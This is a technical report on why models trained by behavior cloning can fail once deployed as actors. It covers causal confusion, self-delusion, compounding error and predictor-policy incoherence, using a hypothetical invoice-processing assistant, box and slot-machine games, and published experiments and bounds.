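# Failure modes when predictors trained on observed behavior are deployed as actors

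## From predicting behavior to acting

A predictor is a machine-learning model that gives the probability of what comes next in recorded data. Engineers train it by supervised learning, which means giving it an input from the record, comparing its output with what actually came next, and adjusting it to give that continuation a higher probability. The record may contain chess games, a driver's steering, or much of the text on the internet, which large language models are first trained on. An actor is a system whose outputs somebody carries out, so that they affect what the system observes next. One model can be both, as when a model predicts a grandmaster's moves and someone plays those moves on a board. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) give this example in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* and warn that in most cases a model that predicts a capable expert does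 not make a comparably capable agent.

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) reports that Pomerleau noticed in 1989 that a system trained on demonstrations meets different inputs once it acts on its own. Researchers have since described several ways such a system can fail. It can misidentify the causes of the behavior it learned from, its small errors can build up, and its outputs can change the data it later receives. Any of these can happen even if the system has a good prediction score.

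### How a predictor becomes an actor

Most of the vocabulary comes from imitation learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems on demonstrations instead of rewards. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, written p(a | x) for action a and situation x. The expert is the person or system whose recorded behavior the model learns from. An expert need not be skilled. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, stress that their expert is an arbitrary policy and need not be optimal. A trajectory is the sequence of observations and actions recorded in one run, and the horizon is the number of steps in the task. Behavior cloning means training a policy by supervised learning to predict the expert's recorded actions. It usually does this by searching for the policy that maximizes the sum of log p(a | x) over all the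 expert's recorded steps.

The simplest way to turn a predictor into an actor is to sample an action from p(a | x) and carry it out. Another way is to condition on success. Each training trajectory begins with a label for its outcome, and in deployment the operator sets that label to "success" and has the model predict the next action. The model then predicts the action that successful agents in the data tended to take, which, as Douglas and colleagues point out, is not always the action that gives this actor the best chance of success. Prompting a language model is a looser version of the same method. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, treat a prompt as a condition on what text exists in the world, from which the model predicts the rest.

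Web pages contain few examples of a program operating other programs, so developers usually fine-tune a language agent's model (train it further on a smaller, chosen set of data). The data are transcripts in which an expert, often a stronger model, reasons and calls tools such as a search engine. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) did this with 100,000 examples and a 32-billion-parameter model. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026), which presents two research agents, explains that no tool runs during this stage of training. The model receives the results that the expert's tools returned, as recorded in the transcript, and learns to reproduce the expert's next thought and next call.

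If the model predicts a useless search query during training, its next input is still the result of the expert's query, so it continues from a good position. In deployment, software runs the model's own query, and the model has to continue from whatever that returns.

### What the prediction score leaves out

The failures in this report follow from a change in where the model's inputs come from. In training, they all come from the expert's run, but once the model acts, each input depends on its own earlier outputs. The resulting difference between the situations in the training data and those the model meets when it acts is called distribution shift; the textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) uses the older statistical name, covariate shift. Accuracy on held-out records, which the developers kept out of training, is averaged over the expert's situations,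 while performance in use is averaged over the model's own. The two averages are about the same for a program that labels X-ray images, since its label for one patient has no effect on the next patient's image, but they can differ widely for a model that acts.

Spencer and colleagues distinguish two ways a system's actions can affect its later input. An action can change the world that the system then observes, or the system can take its own previous actions directly as input. Both happen with a language agent, because its earlier words and tool calls stay in the text it reads.

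*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) tested whether policies that better predict a demonstrator's actions also perform better on a low-cost robot arm. Cowling trained four kinds of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations of picking up a green ball and dropping it in a basket. He measured their error on 25 held-out demonstrations, then ran 930 attempts on the robot. With 200 demonstrations, policies with lower held-out error tended to do worse on the robot (the rank correlation between error and success was 0.90). The policy with the lowest error overall succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts, and in 96% of its attempts the arm never left its resting position. The held-out demonstrations could not have revealed this failure, because the demonstrator always moved. When Cowling removed the idle moments before the first movement from the training data, matched models went from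 2 successes in 40 attempts to 34 in 70.

Part of that inversion is an artifact, since the error covers a longer stretch of future actions for some policies than for others. But SmolVLA and π0.5 can be compared directly, and their held-out errors were nearly equal (4.98 and 5.11) while their success rates were 38% and 73%. Held-out error still predicted success well for SmolVLA among the attempts in which the arm started. Within each kind of policy, lower error also went with more success, though no more strongly than one would expect from the number of demonstrations alone. These results come from one arm and one task, so they don't show how common any of this is. *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026), a study of robotic chess, found something similar. With 100 demonstrations, the model with the lowest held-out loss had a success rate of zero, while models from later in the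 same training, with more than double that loss, reached 10%.

For agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing, the evidence is more mixed. *GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes step-by-step scores on recorded data as weak predictors of success on live tasks during reinforcement learning. Many screens allow several good actions, but the recording contains only the demonstrator's choice, so the score counts the others as mistakes. *OpenCUA* (2025), however, reports a clear positive relation between the two measures for tasks limited to 15 steps. In *UItron* (2025), the same models did consistently better live than on recorded data, because they could recover from mistakes live, whereas one wrong step in the recorded version failed the whole task. Recorded scores can therefore err in either direction, so although they are decent evidence that a model has learned something,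 they are a poor substitute for testing it live.

### The clerk and the assistant

A hypothetical firm wants an office assistant to handle its suppliers' invoices. For three years, its software has logged every screen a skilled clerk saw and every key she pressed. The firm trains a language model on these logs by behavior cloning, finds that it predicts her actions in a held-out month almost perfectly, and gives it her login.

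In April 2026, LeadDev's *Meta is watching workers' clicks and keystrokes to train AI* (2026) described a Meta program to log employees' clicks and keystrokes as training data. A spokesperson said that models meant to complete everyday computer tasks need real examples of how people do them. In June, Fadilpašić's *Meta investigates security concerns of internal mouse-tracking tech used to track employees* (2026) reported that Meta would pause the program.

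When a supplier's bank details change, a clerk phones the supplier. If the supplier confirms the change, she ticks a box marked "verified" and releases the payment. The log records the tick and the payment but not the call. A model trained on these logs learns that a release follows a tick. This prediction is always right on held-out logs, because the clerk made a call before every recorded tick. When the model is deployed as an assistant and opens an invoice with new bank details, it predicts that a tick is the most likely next action and ticks the box. It then predicts the release from its own tick, even though nobody has phoned the supplier.

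The call is a confounder, a variable that influences two others and so makes them correlate without either causing the other. A policy suffers from causal confusion when it relies on such a correlate of the expert's action instead of the action's cause. The assistant has also treated its own tick as evidence that a call took place, an error that theorists call self-delusion. As Douglas and colleagues argue, this kind of failure does not come from predicting the data badly, so a larger model trained on more data of the same sort, such as three more years of these logs, will still have it.

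Even if the log had included the calls and the assistant had learned exactly what the clerk's decisions depended on, it would still make occasional mistakes. Suppose it swaps two digits in a supplier number, and a screen opens that offers to merge duplicate supplier records. The clerk never swapped the digits, so the log doesn't show this screen or how to get out of it. The assistant relies on the most similar screens it has seen and clicks "confirm", as the clerk did on most screens. This merges two different suppliers' records, and the next screen is even less like those in the log. In such compounding error, early mistakes lead to situations where further mistakes are more likely, so the total can grow faster than the length of the task. Theorists have tried to bound this growth.

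The third failure can occur on the kind of screen the clerk saw daily. To choose the expense code for an invoice, she used to look up how she had booked earlier invoices from the same supplier. This was a sound habit because she had made those entries carefully herself. The assistant learned the habit from her, but the entries it looks up may be its own. In March it wrongly books the first invoice from a new courier under office supplies. In April it looks up the March entry and uses the same code, and by autumn every past entry for that courier is wrong in the same way. If the firm later retrains the model on that year's books, the wrong code becomes training data too.

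The failures differ in what would have prevented them. Logging the phone calls would have given the model the real reason for the payment, but would not have prevented the swapped digits. Logs of the clerk recovering from her own slips would have helped at the merge screen, but not with the courier, where nothing looked like a slip. To prevent the courier failure, the firm would have had to check the assistant's entries before adding them to the history, or at least keep them separate from the clerk's.

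One failure can lead to the next. A fraudster writes in a real supplier's name and asks for payment to a new account. The assistant ticks the box and pays. The records now show that the firm has paid this account before, so the next invoice shows no change of details and nothing prompts the assistant to verify it. Weeks later the real supplier sends a final demand. The clerk paid on time and so never received one, which leaves the assistant with no example to follow.

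Researchers disagree about which failures come from misread causes and which from distribution shift. In the standard example, a car learns from human drivers that whoever is braking now was nearly always braking a moment ago. It brakes once by mistake, treats its own braking as a cue to keep braking, and stays stopped. De Haan and colleagues described failures of this type in 2019 as a mistake about causes. Spencer and colleagues reply that the record in those experiments included every relevant variable, so nothing was confounded. They argue that cloning would have found the right policy with unlimited data covering every situation. They attribute the failures to finite data or too limited a model, which left the learner relying on a feature that its own actions then changed. They grant that if a cause is missing from the record, the policy fails however much data it has. By that test,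 the payment without a phone call is a true causal failure, while the stalled car is a case of distribution shift that resembles one.

### Current language agents

Almost none of today's leading language agents are pure imitators. Their developers pretrain them as predictors and then train them further, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model acts, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. In its report on the agent model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek (2026) describes a standard paradigm of pretraining followed by supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's judgment of text the student produced. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 also describes pretraining followed by post-training and fine-tuning, and it examines the models'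 behavior in reinforcement-learning environments.

Reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation both supply on-policy data, which comes from situations the model has reached by its own actions, while behavior cloning does not. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), a paper on training web agents from a teacher's transcripts, points out that a cloned model learns from situations the teacher reached but continues from its own output when in use. Results on pure imitation therefore do not automatically apply to current language agents, and anyone who applies them has to show that the later training left the failure in place. In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues were already unsure whether a model is still well described as a predictor after reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the score reflects people's preferences.

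Imitation is still a stage in the standard training sequence, and some developers may reasonably stop there. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) compared training methods on models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and found supervised fine-tuning the most reliable on tasks like those in the training data. With the amount of data held equal, adding reinforcement learning brought no consistent benefit. In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, however, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with a reinforcement-learning stage did better on average than the best model without one. How much of an agent's behavior still comes from imitation is therefore a separate question for each system.

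### What each kind of evidence can establish

A theorem shows what must or cannot happen if its assumptions hold. Many theorems about imitation are worst-case bounds, which limit how badly an imitator can perform but don't show how badly it usually performs. They also tend to assume that the model can, in principle, represent the expert's policy exactly. Foster and colleagues, whose own results are favorable to behavior cloning, concede that the assumptions in this theory are often too coarse to explain the instabilities that practitioners run into.

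Controlled experiments can isolate a cause, because the experimenter changes one thing and keeps the rest fixed, but their results depend heavily on the choice of task. Spencer and colleagues found that plain behavior cloning does very well on the benchmarks common in their field, and concluded that these were too easy to produce compounding errors at all. Good results on such benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that a method prevents those errors.

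Observations of systems in use show that a failure happens outside the laboratory, and sometimes how much harm it does, but they are weaker evidence of its cause. An auditor who found the fraudulent payment in the firm's books could not tell from the entry whether the assistant had misread the tick or had failed to navigate an unfamiliar screen.

Trials of a remedy establish that it reduces a failure under the conditions of the trial, but they don't identify the cause, because one remedy can work on several causes. In interactive correction, for example, an expert shows the learner what to do in situations the learner has reached itself (the standard algorithm is DAgger). This would probably have taught the assistant both to leave the payment alone until someone had phoned and to back out of the merge screen.

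## Theory of causes: why a model's own actions are not evidence

The office assistant treated its own tick as a sign that somebody had phoned the supplier. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, reduced this error to a game simple enough to solve by hand. One box holds a prize and another holds a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The record includes which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

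A model trained on these records learns that the expert opens box 1 half the time and that an opened box always contains the prize. Both are true of the expert, and nobody who lacks the expert's knowledge could predict better. When the model has to play, it picks a box by sampling from its prediction of the expert's choice, which amounts to tossing a coin. It then predicts that the box contains the prize with probability 1, when the correct probability is 1/2.

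### Conditioning and intervening

Let θ be the number of the box with the prize and a the number of the box that somebody opens. Suppose the model has picked box 1. If it conditions on this choice, it treats a = 1 like any other recorded fact, and Bayes' rule gives

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2) = 1.

The 1 and the 0 in front of the halves are the probabilities that the expert opens box 1 when the prize is in box 1 and when it is in box 2. Since the expert never opens the wrong box, the choice alone rules out θ = 2, and the predicted probability of a prize is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. (A trained network doesn't go through this calculation. It arrives at the same number because every opened box in the record held the prize.)

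An intervention, do(a = 1), sets the choice from outside. The expert's rule no longer applies. The coin has replaced it, and the coin picks box 1 with probability 1/2 wherever the prize is:

P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = (1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/2.

The choice now carries no information about the prize, so the probability of finding it is 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2.

The distinction between observing a variable and setting it is standard in statistics. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch et al., 2022) explains it with a farmer's sprinkler whose running time depends on the season. Someone who sees the sprinkler run for ten minutes learns something about the season, and therefore about how much rain fell, but someone who turns it on by hand for ten minutes learns nothing about either. To calculate the effect of turning it on, one writes the joint probability as a product of each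 variable's probability given its causes, then deletes the factor that describes how the sprinkler is normally set.

To know which factor to delete, one has to know what causes what, and the data may not settle that. Ortega and colleagues point out that the same calculation would give a different answer if the choice of box came causally before the position of the prize. Imagine a host who waits for the player to choose and then puts the prize in the chosen box. The records of this game would look exactly like those of the original, even if they included the position of the prize. But choosing box 1 would now cause the prize to be there, so the correct probability of finding it in box 1 after do(a = 1) would be 1. More records of either game would not help a learner find out which one it is about to play.

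The false prediction doesn't change the player's odds in a single round, because a player who can't see the prize wins half the time whatever it expects. It does harm when the player has another decision to make.

### Many steps

Suppose that θ stays fixed while the model acts several times, and that the expert's choices depend only on θ. After each action aᵢ the model receives an observation oᵢ. A model that conditions on everything weights each possible θ by

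P(θ) × P(a₁ | θ) P(o₁ | θ, a₁) × P(a₂ | θ) P(o₂ | θ, a₂) × …

The correct weight leaves out the factors P(aᵢ | θ), which describe how the expert would have chosen:

P(θ) × P(o₁ | θ, a₁) × P(o₂ | θ, a₂) × …

The model may learn from the consequences of its actions, but not from the fact that it took them.

Ortega and colleagues illustrate the difference with a five-armed slot machine. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert knows which arm is best, pulls it with probability 0.6, and pulls each of the others with probability 0.1. If the model pulls arm 3 and conditions on that pull, the odds that arm 3 is the best, relative to any other given arm, rise by a factor of 0.6/0.1 = 6. A payout then multiplies the odds by 3, and a failure divides them by 3, so the odds double even after a pull that pays nothing. If the model instead treats the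 pull as an intervention, only the result counts as evidence, and the same failure cuts the odds to a third of their original value.

They show three runs of twenty rounds for each method, with arm 1 as the best. When the model treated its own actions as evidence, it pulled arm 3 nineteen times and won five times in one run, settled on arm 2 in another, and found the right arm in the third. When it treated its actions as interventions, it was mostly pulling arm 1 by the end of all three runs. Six runs are only an illustration, but *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studied a close variant systematically, varying how often the expert made mistakes and how often the feedback was false. Each learner played for 2,000 steps in 100 trials per setting.

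The learner that treated its pulls as interventions matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information. The learner that conditioned on its pulls matched the expert in some settings, but in others it repeated its first, random choice indefinitely and so was right in only one trial out of five. Swamy and colleagues call this latching, and relate it to earlier reports of cars controlled by behavior cloning that kept repeating their last steering or braking command. A small change in either error rate could turn success into failure. Conditioning worked in more settings when the expert made more mistakes, which makes sense, since a pull by an unreliable expert is weaker evidence about the best arm. Unlike any trained network, both learners computed exact probabilities from the true rules of the game, so neither a shortage of data nor a small network can explain the latching.

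In a conversation, a language model receives its own words and the user's as one stream of text. Only the user's words are evidence about what the user knows and wants. A model that treats its own words as evidence too could keep asserting its own false statements.

### A cure that needs the expert

Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy called counterfactual teaching. During training, the learner acts and the environment responds. At every step the expert, who knows θ, names the action it would take in the learner's place. The learner receives a penalty of −log P(the expert's action), which is small if the learner gave that action a high probability. The game then continues from the learner's own action, and the expert's action is never carried out.

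In a two-round version of the box game where the prize stays put, the learner might open box 1 and find the frog, which never happens in the recorded games. The expert then names box 2 as the one to open next. After enough such games, the learner learns to switch boxes when it finds a frog and stay when it finds the prize.

This training works because the learner chose the actions in its histories without knowing θ. Given its observations, those actions add no information about θ, so a model has to rely on the observations to fit the expert's advice well. Ortega and colleagues prove that the penalty is lowest when the learner's probability for each action equals the expert's probability given the observations and do(earlier actions). The proof assumes finite sets of actions and observations and a model flexible enough to represent the best solution.

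The procedure resembles DAgger, but DAgger was designed to handle the unfamiliar situations that a learner's mistakes lead to. As Ortega and colleagues note, DAgger's advantage over cloning shrinks as the learner gets better at predicting the expert, and disappears if it predicts perfectly. When there is a hidden cause, even a perfect predictor still needs the expert's advice. According to Swamy and colleagues, the procedure is equivalent to FORWARD, an earlier interactive method that Ross and Bagnell published in 2010.

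It is hard to get the same effect from existing records, without calling the expert back. Suppose a record shows the expert opening box 2, but the learner in training picks box 1. The record doesn't show what was in box 1. Another record might show the expert opening box 1, but in that game the prize was somewhere else. Ortega and colleagues stress that the problem remains even if the records contain every possible sequence, because the expert's knowledge shaped which sequences occurred with which θ. In 2021, they saw no general way to train such a learner offline without assumptions about the hidden cause, and called this an open problem.

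Counterfactual teaching is also limited because an expert who can see the prize has no reason to show the learner how to look for it. Swamy and colleagues cite an earlier proof that interactive imitation of an expert with extra knowledge converges to the QMDP approximation, a policy that acts as though all uncertainty will be gone after the next step. Such a policy uses information it happens to receive but takes no action just to gather more. This does little harm on the slot machine, where every pull produces feedback anyway. It matters more when the learner must take a separate action to get information, such as asking a question, that the expert never needs to take.

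### When a hidden cause does no harm

The delusion disappears when nothing relevant is hidden. If the model sees θ before it acts, its action provides no further information about θ, and conditioning gives the same answer as intervening. Ortega and colleagues add that observations are often rich enough to reveal θ indirectly, so they expect the problem to be minor in many practical domains.

The slot machine example qualifies this, because the feedback there would eventually have revealed the best arm, yet the conditioned learner still latched because its own pulls outweighed the feedback. For later information to rescue a learner in Swamy and colleagues' analysis, the history must eventually identify the hidden context, the learner must be able to recover from early mistakes, and the training must include the learner's own histories. Under these conditions, the learner's average performance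 per step approaches the expert's as the episode gets longer. For cloning, their bound on the loss includes the sum of all errors since the first step, and they prove that cloning loses that much in some problems.

They also trained simulated robots to run at a target speed that only the expert knew at the start. In one task the learner saw whether it was running too fast or too slowly, and in the other it was told the target at step 200. Adding the last five time steps to the learner's input made the cloned policies worse in both tasks, even though this history should have helped them infer the target. Policies trained with DAgger did not get sharply worse. There were only four runs per condition, but the direction of the effect matches the theory, which predicts that a cloned policy can come to rely on the past actions in its input.

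A hidden cause can do harm even without delusion, because the learner doesn't know what to do. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives an example in which a drone films cars on a highway. The footage shows speeds and positions but not the tail light of the car in front, which the driver also reacts to. In a version with yes-or-no variables, the driver always does the right thing and scores 1. Without the tail light, the driver's actions look like coin tosses, so a policy that copies their frequencies perfectly acts at random and scores 0.5. The policy makes only one decision, so it cannot misread an earlier action of its own.

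Zhang and colleagues study when a learner can be sure of matching an expert's results despite hidden variables. If the learner sees everything that influenced the expert's action, cloning is enough. Otherwise, matching is possible exactly when the causal diagram contains a set of variables that the learner can observe and that, once held fixed, leave no connection between the action and the outcome except the action's own effect. A hidden cause that influences only the action is therefore harmless. If the clerk's mood decided which of two routine invoices she opened first, and the order made no difference, the log could omit her mood. What the supplier said on the phone does matter, because it determined both whether she paid and whether paying was right.

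Extra inputs can also make a policy worse. In a simulation based on real highway recordings, Zhang and colleagues added the braking of a car in the left lane. This braking depended on the same tail light that the driver reacted to and also on the weather, which affected the outcome. A policy that uses the neighbor's braking therefore links the driver's action to the weather, although the two are unrelated. A policy that used only the speed of the car in front reproduced the expert's distribution of outcomes almost exactly, at a distance of 0.0018. Adding the neighbor's braking increased the distance to 0.2937.

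This standard is strict because the learner has to match the expert in every world that fits the diagram. A particular imitator may still do well when the standard isn't met, but there is no guarantee. Zhang and colleagues also show that the frequencies in the data can sometimes make imitation possible where the diagram alone doesn't, for instance when the records include an intermediate variable through which the action has all its effects. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) extended the exact condition from one decision to many. All of these results require somebody to draw the diagram, which is feasible for a highway but hard to imagine for the text of the internet.

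### Predictor-policy incoherence

In the cases so far, the model lacked some fact about the world. Douglas and colleagues found a related fault that occurs when the state of the world is fully visible but it is uncertain which agent is acting. In this fault, which they call predictor-policy incoherence, a model conditioned on success chooses actions as if its later actions will be as poor as those of the agents in its data.

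Their example is a game of three rounds, in each of which the player lays down a diamond or a heart. Three diamonds win for certain. Any sequence that starts with a heart wins with probability 1/2, and everything else loses. The best play is obviously three diamonds. But the training data come from players who choose at random. After a first diamond, such a player wins only if the next two cards also happen to be diamonds, which has a probability of 1/4. After a first heart it wins with probability 1/2. Conditioning on a win gives

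P(diamond first | win) = (1/2 × 1/4) / (1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/3.

This correctly describes past winners, two thirds of whom started with a heart, but it is a poor rule for play. If the model starts with a diamond, conditioning on a win makes it choose diamonds in both remaining rounds, because no other continuation wins. Its chance of winning after a first diamond is therefore 1, but it picks its first card as though that chance were 1/4.

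A follow-up paper, *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (Karwowski and Douglas, 2025), describes this as a confusion of two questions. The relevant question is which action leads to success if the conditioned model also makes the later choices, but conditioning answers which action leads to success if the agents in the data make those choices.

The remedy is to let the model play, train it on its successful games, and repeat. Write πₖ(a | s) for the probability of action a in situation s after k rounds, with π₀ for the players in the data. Each round applies the rule

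πₖ₊₁(a | s) = πₖ(a | s) × Pₖ(win | s, a) / Pₖ(win | s),

where Pₖ is the probability of winning if πₖ makes all the later choices. An action gains probability if it wins more often than the policy's average in that situation. In the card game, π₁ starts with a diamond with probability 1/3. From then on a first diamond always wins and a first heart wins half the time, so the odds in favor of the diamond double with every round. Its probability goes from 1/3 to 1/2, 2/3, 4/5, 8/9 and on towards 1. The overall chance of winning is 3/8 for the random players, 2/3 for the conditioned model, and then 3/4, 5/6 and 9/10.

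Douglas and colleagues prove that this process converges to an optimal policy. Their theorem assumes a game with a fixed number of steps, finitely many situations and actions, and a reward of 0 or 1 that depends only on how the game ends. The starting policy must also give every action a nonzero probability in every situation. This last condition is needed because the rule multiplies old probabilities, so an action that starts at zero stays at zero. For example, if nobody in the data ever started with a diamond, the model would never do so, however many times it was retrained.

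The argument starts at the last step and works backwards. At the last step, the probability of an action after k rounds is proportional to π₀(a | s) × P(win | s, a)ᵏ, so if an action wins half as often as the best one, its probability relative to the best one halves each round. Once the choices at the last step have settled, the chances of winning after each choice at the step before are stable, and the same reasoning applies there.

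The proof describes the best play as a fixed sequence of actions, which suits the card game better than a game in which chance intervenes between moves and a good player has to respond. However, the result doesn't depend on this proof. In *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021) had already proved convergence for an older algorithm that multiplies each action's probability by its expected return. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, that is the same rule. Their proof allows for chance, but it requires exact knowledge of the expected returns and a separate, freely adjustable probability for every action in every situation. A neural network trained on a finite sample of games meets neither requirement. A rare but excellent action may be missing from the sampled wins, and training may then eliminate it permanently.

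Karwowski and Douglas add that no round of ideal retraining lowers the expected return. They also show that when chance plays no part until the final payoff, k rounds of retraining give the same policy as conditioning the original model once on a stricter event. In the card game, this event would be for the same sequence of cards to win k independent payoffs. Instead of retraining the model, an operator could therefore do the computation while the model is in use, for example by generating many attempts and keeping the best.

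### Two toy experiments

Retraining should also help against self-delusion, even without an expert. When a model opens boxes at random and sees what is in them, half of its new records contain a frog. After training on these records, it predicts the prize with probability 1/2. Douglas and colleagues tested this with a simulated padlock of 15 switches. They describe a code whose first ten digits were the same in every game and whose last five were random. The experts in the data knew the whole code. A small transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) was trained for 2,000 iterations on the experts' games, then for another 2,000 on its own attempts, labeled as successes or failures.

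Delusion was measured as the divergence between the model's predicted probability that the lock was open and the true probability. A model that is certain of something with a true probability of 1/4 would score 1.386. The measure fell from 1.3863 to 0.1773, so the model had largely stopped predicting success after flipping the last switches. But its rate of opening the lock rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%.

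This gap is not very surprising, because a model can learn that it doesn't know the code without learning the code. It could still have done better by trying more combinations, as Douglas and colleagues expected it to. A player who gets the first ten switches right and then flips each of the last five once tries 6 of the 32 settings of those five, and so opens the lock in at most 18.75% of games. The retrained model succeeded less often than that, so there is no sign that it learned to keep searching. Even its small gain may have come from extra training, because it was compared with a model trained from scratch on random play (0.05%) rather than one given 2,000 more iterations of expert games. The experiment is good evidence that feedback corrects a model's predictions about its own actions, but very weak evidence that this makes the model a better actor.

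The incoherence experiment used tic-tac-toe. A transformer with 2.7 million parameters learned from all 255,168 possible games. Conditioned on victory, it played against an opponent that moved at random, and it was fine-tuned twice on 10,000 of its own games. A win counted as 1 and a draw as 0.5. The measure of incoherence was how far the model's moves when conditioned on victory diverged from its moves without the condition. This divergence would be zero in a fully coherent model, because conditioning on victory would change nothing. The results are averages over four repetitions.

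| Victory-conditioned model | Score, moving first | Divergence, moving first | Score, moving second | Divergence, moving second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.713 | 4.48 | 0.615 | 6.06 |
| After one round | 0.823 | 4.05 | 0.678 | 5.20 |
| After two rounds | 0.833 | 4.63 | 0.683 | 5.68 |

The model clearly played better, mostly after the first round. The divergence fell and then rose, and for the first player it ended slightly higher than it began. Douglas and colleagues had warned that under their theory, greater coherence is guaranteed only in the limit of endless retraining, so this result doesn't contradict them. But the experiment can't show that the model improved because it became more coherent, because training on games with more wins could raise the score by itself.

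One result does fit the theory, which predicts that after one round of retraining, the model without the victory condition will play like the earlier model with it. Their scores for moving first were close (0.725 and 0.713). After the second round, the corresponding scores were further apart (0.768 and 0.823).

Karwowski and Douglas later replaced the measure with one that compares a policy with the choices that its own future play would justify. A policy can be coherent by this measure without being optimal. They did exact calculations on 140 small, randomly generated decision problems, each with at most 122 situations. Across four rounds of retraining, policies with lower incoherence tended to have higher returns, with a correlation of 0.86 when they pooled all the rounds. They say the natural next step is to experiment on sequence models, where researchers control the training data and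 can compute both answers.

### Why more of the same data does not help

The two games support Douglas and colleagues' claim that scale cannot remove these faults. With more records, a model's predictions get closer to the true frequencies in the records, which are 1 for the prize and 1/3 for the first diamond. Both values are wrong for an actor, so learning them more accurately does not correct the error.

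However, the claim depends on what counts as the same data. Suppose a share q of the recorded players had opened a box without knowing where the prize was. The frequency of prizes would then be 1 − q/2, and if anything in the record marked these players, a model could learn to predict 1/2 for them. An operator who ran the model under that mark would get the right prediction. Similarly, if one player in ten in the card game always laid three diamonds, the probability of a first diamond given a win would rise from 33% to 49%. If those players were labeled, one could condition on the label and get perfect play. Douglas and colleagues implicitly accept this, since they expect incoherence where one can't condition a model specifically on competent agents.

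Large language models learn from the internet, which contains many guesses, mistakes, corrections and hints about who is competent, rather than from the records of one all-knowing expert. A larger model may be better at using those hints or at inferring a hidden fact from a long context. The argument also assumes that the operator only samples from the model's predictions and that the model cannot tell its own actions from recorded ones. Scale won't help where these assumptions hold, but it might where they fail, and only experiments can settle how far they fail for a given system. Douglas and colleagues even suggest that the faults could be used deliberately to limit what a powerful predictor can do as an agent.

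## Theory of errors: when small mistakes grow with the length of a task

Even when nothing is hidden from it, a cloned policy makes occasional mistakes, and how much harm they do depends on whether it can recover. Suppose a policy errs on 1% of steps in a task of 100 steps. If it corrects each error immediately, about 1 step is bad on average. If it can never recover, every step from the first error onwards is bad, so the probability that step t is bad is 1 − 0.99ᵗ. Summing this over all 100 steps gives an average of about 37 bad steps.

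If a predictor cannot recover after its first mistake, every later step is also bad, so the number of bad steps grows faster than the length of the task. At an error rate of 0.1% per step, a 100-step run contains 4.9 bad steps on average and a 200-step run contains 18.8, almost four times as many.

Ross and Bagnell turned this observation into a general bound in 2010. Let H be the horizon, and let ε be the share of steps on which the policy's action differs from the expert's, measured in situations from the expert's own runs. The probability of at least one error in a run is at most εH. If each step is worth at most one point, a run with an error loses at most H points, so the policy's expected total is at most εH × H = εH² below the expert's. For ε = 0.1% and H = 100, the bound is 10 points, about twice the 4.9 in the example, because it is calculated as if every error came on the first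 step. According to Foster and colleagues, Ross and Bagnell also showed that this quadratic growth can occur in a task with only three possible situations.

In most tasks an error costs more than one step and less than the whole run. Theorists measure this with the recoverability parameter μ. Suppose somebody makes one wrong move and the expert takes over for the rest of the run. μ is the largest number of points that such a move can cost, whatever the situation:

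μ = max [Q(x, expert's action) − Q(x, a)],

where Q(x, a) is the expected number of points from taking action a in situation x and then following the expert. In the example, μ is 1 if the expert can undo any error at once, and 100 if nobody can.

A policy's expected loss is at most μ times the expected number of errors in its own runs. If it errs on 1% of the steps it takes, it loses at most μ points on average over 100 steps, and this limit grows linearly with H. But behavior cloning keeps the error rate low only in the expert's runs. After a slip, a cloned policy may face a situation where it nearly always errs, even if an expert could recover in one step, as the clerk might have done at the merge screen. Interactive correction trains the policy on such situations, which is why the classical guarantee for DAgger grows as μH instead of H².

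### Cloning without quadratic growth

Foster and colleagues showed that ordinary cloning can often avoid the quadratic growth too. Their analysis concerns cloning with its usual objective, called the logarithmic loss. Over one run, the sum of log p(a | x) is the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the expert's whole sequence of actions, so training fits entire runs and not just separate steps. For a deterministic expert, who always does the same thing in the same situation, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

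loss ≤ 8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

Here n is the number of recorded runs, |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from, and R is the largest total reward a run can earn. For neural networks, which have infinitely many possible settings, a measure of complexity replaces |Π|. The horizon H does not appear in the bound, so with a million candidate policies and 1,000 recorded runs, the learner loses at most 14% of R with 95% confidence, whether the task has 10 steps or 10,000. But if each step is worth up to one point, R equals H and the bound grows in proportion to H.

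The proof counts runs that contain an error rather than individual erroneous steps. If the expert and the learner start in the same situation and face the same random events, their runs are identical until they first disagree. A disagreement is therefore as likely on the learner's runs as on the expert's, and the learner loses at most R on each run that contains one.

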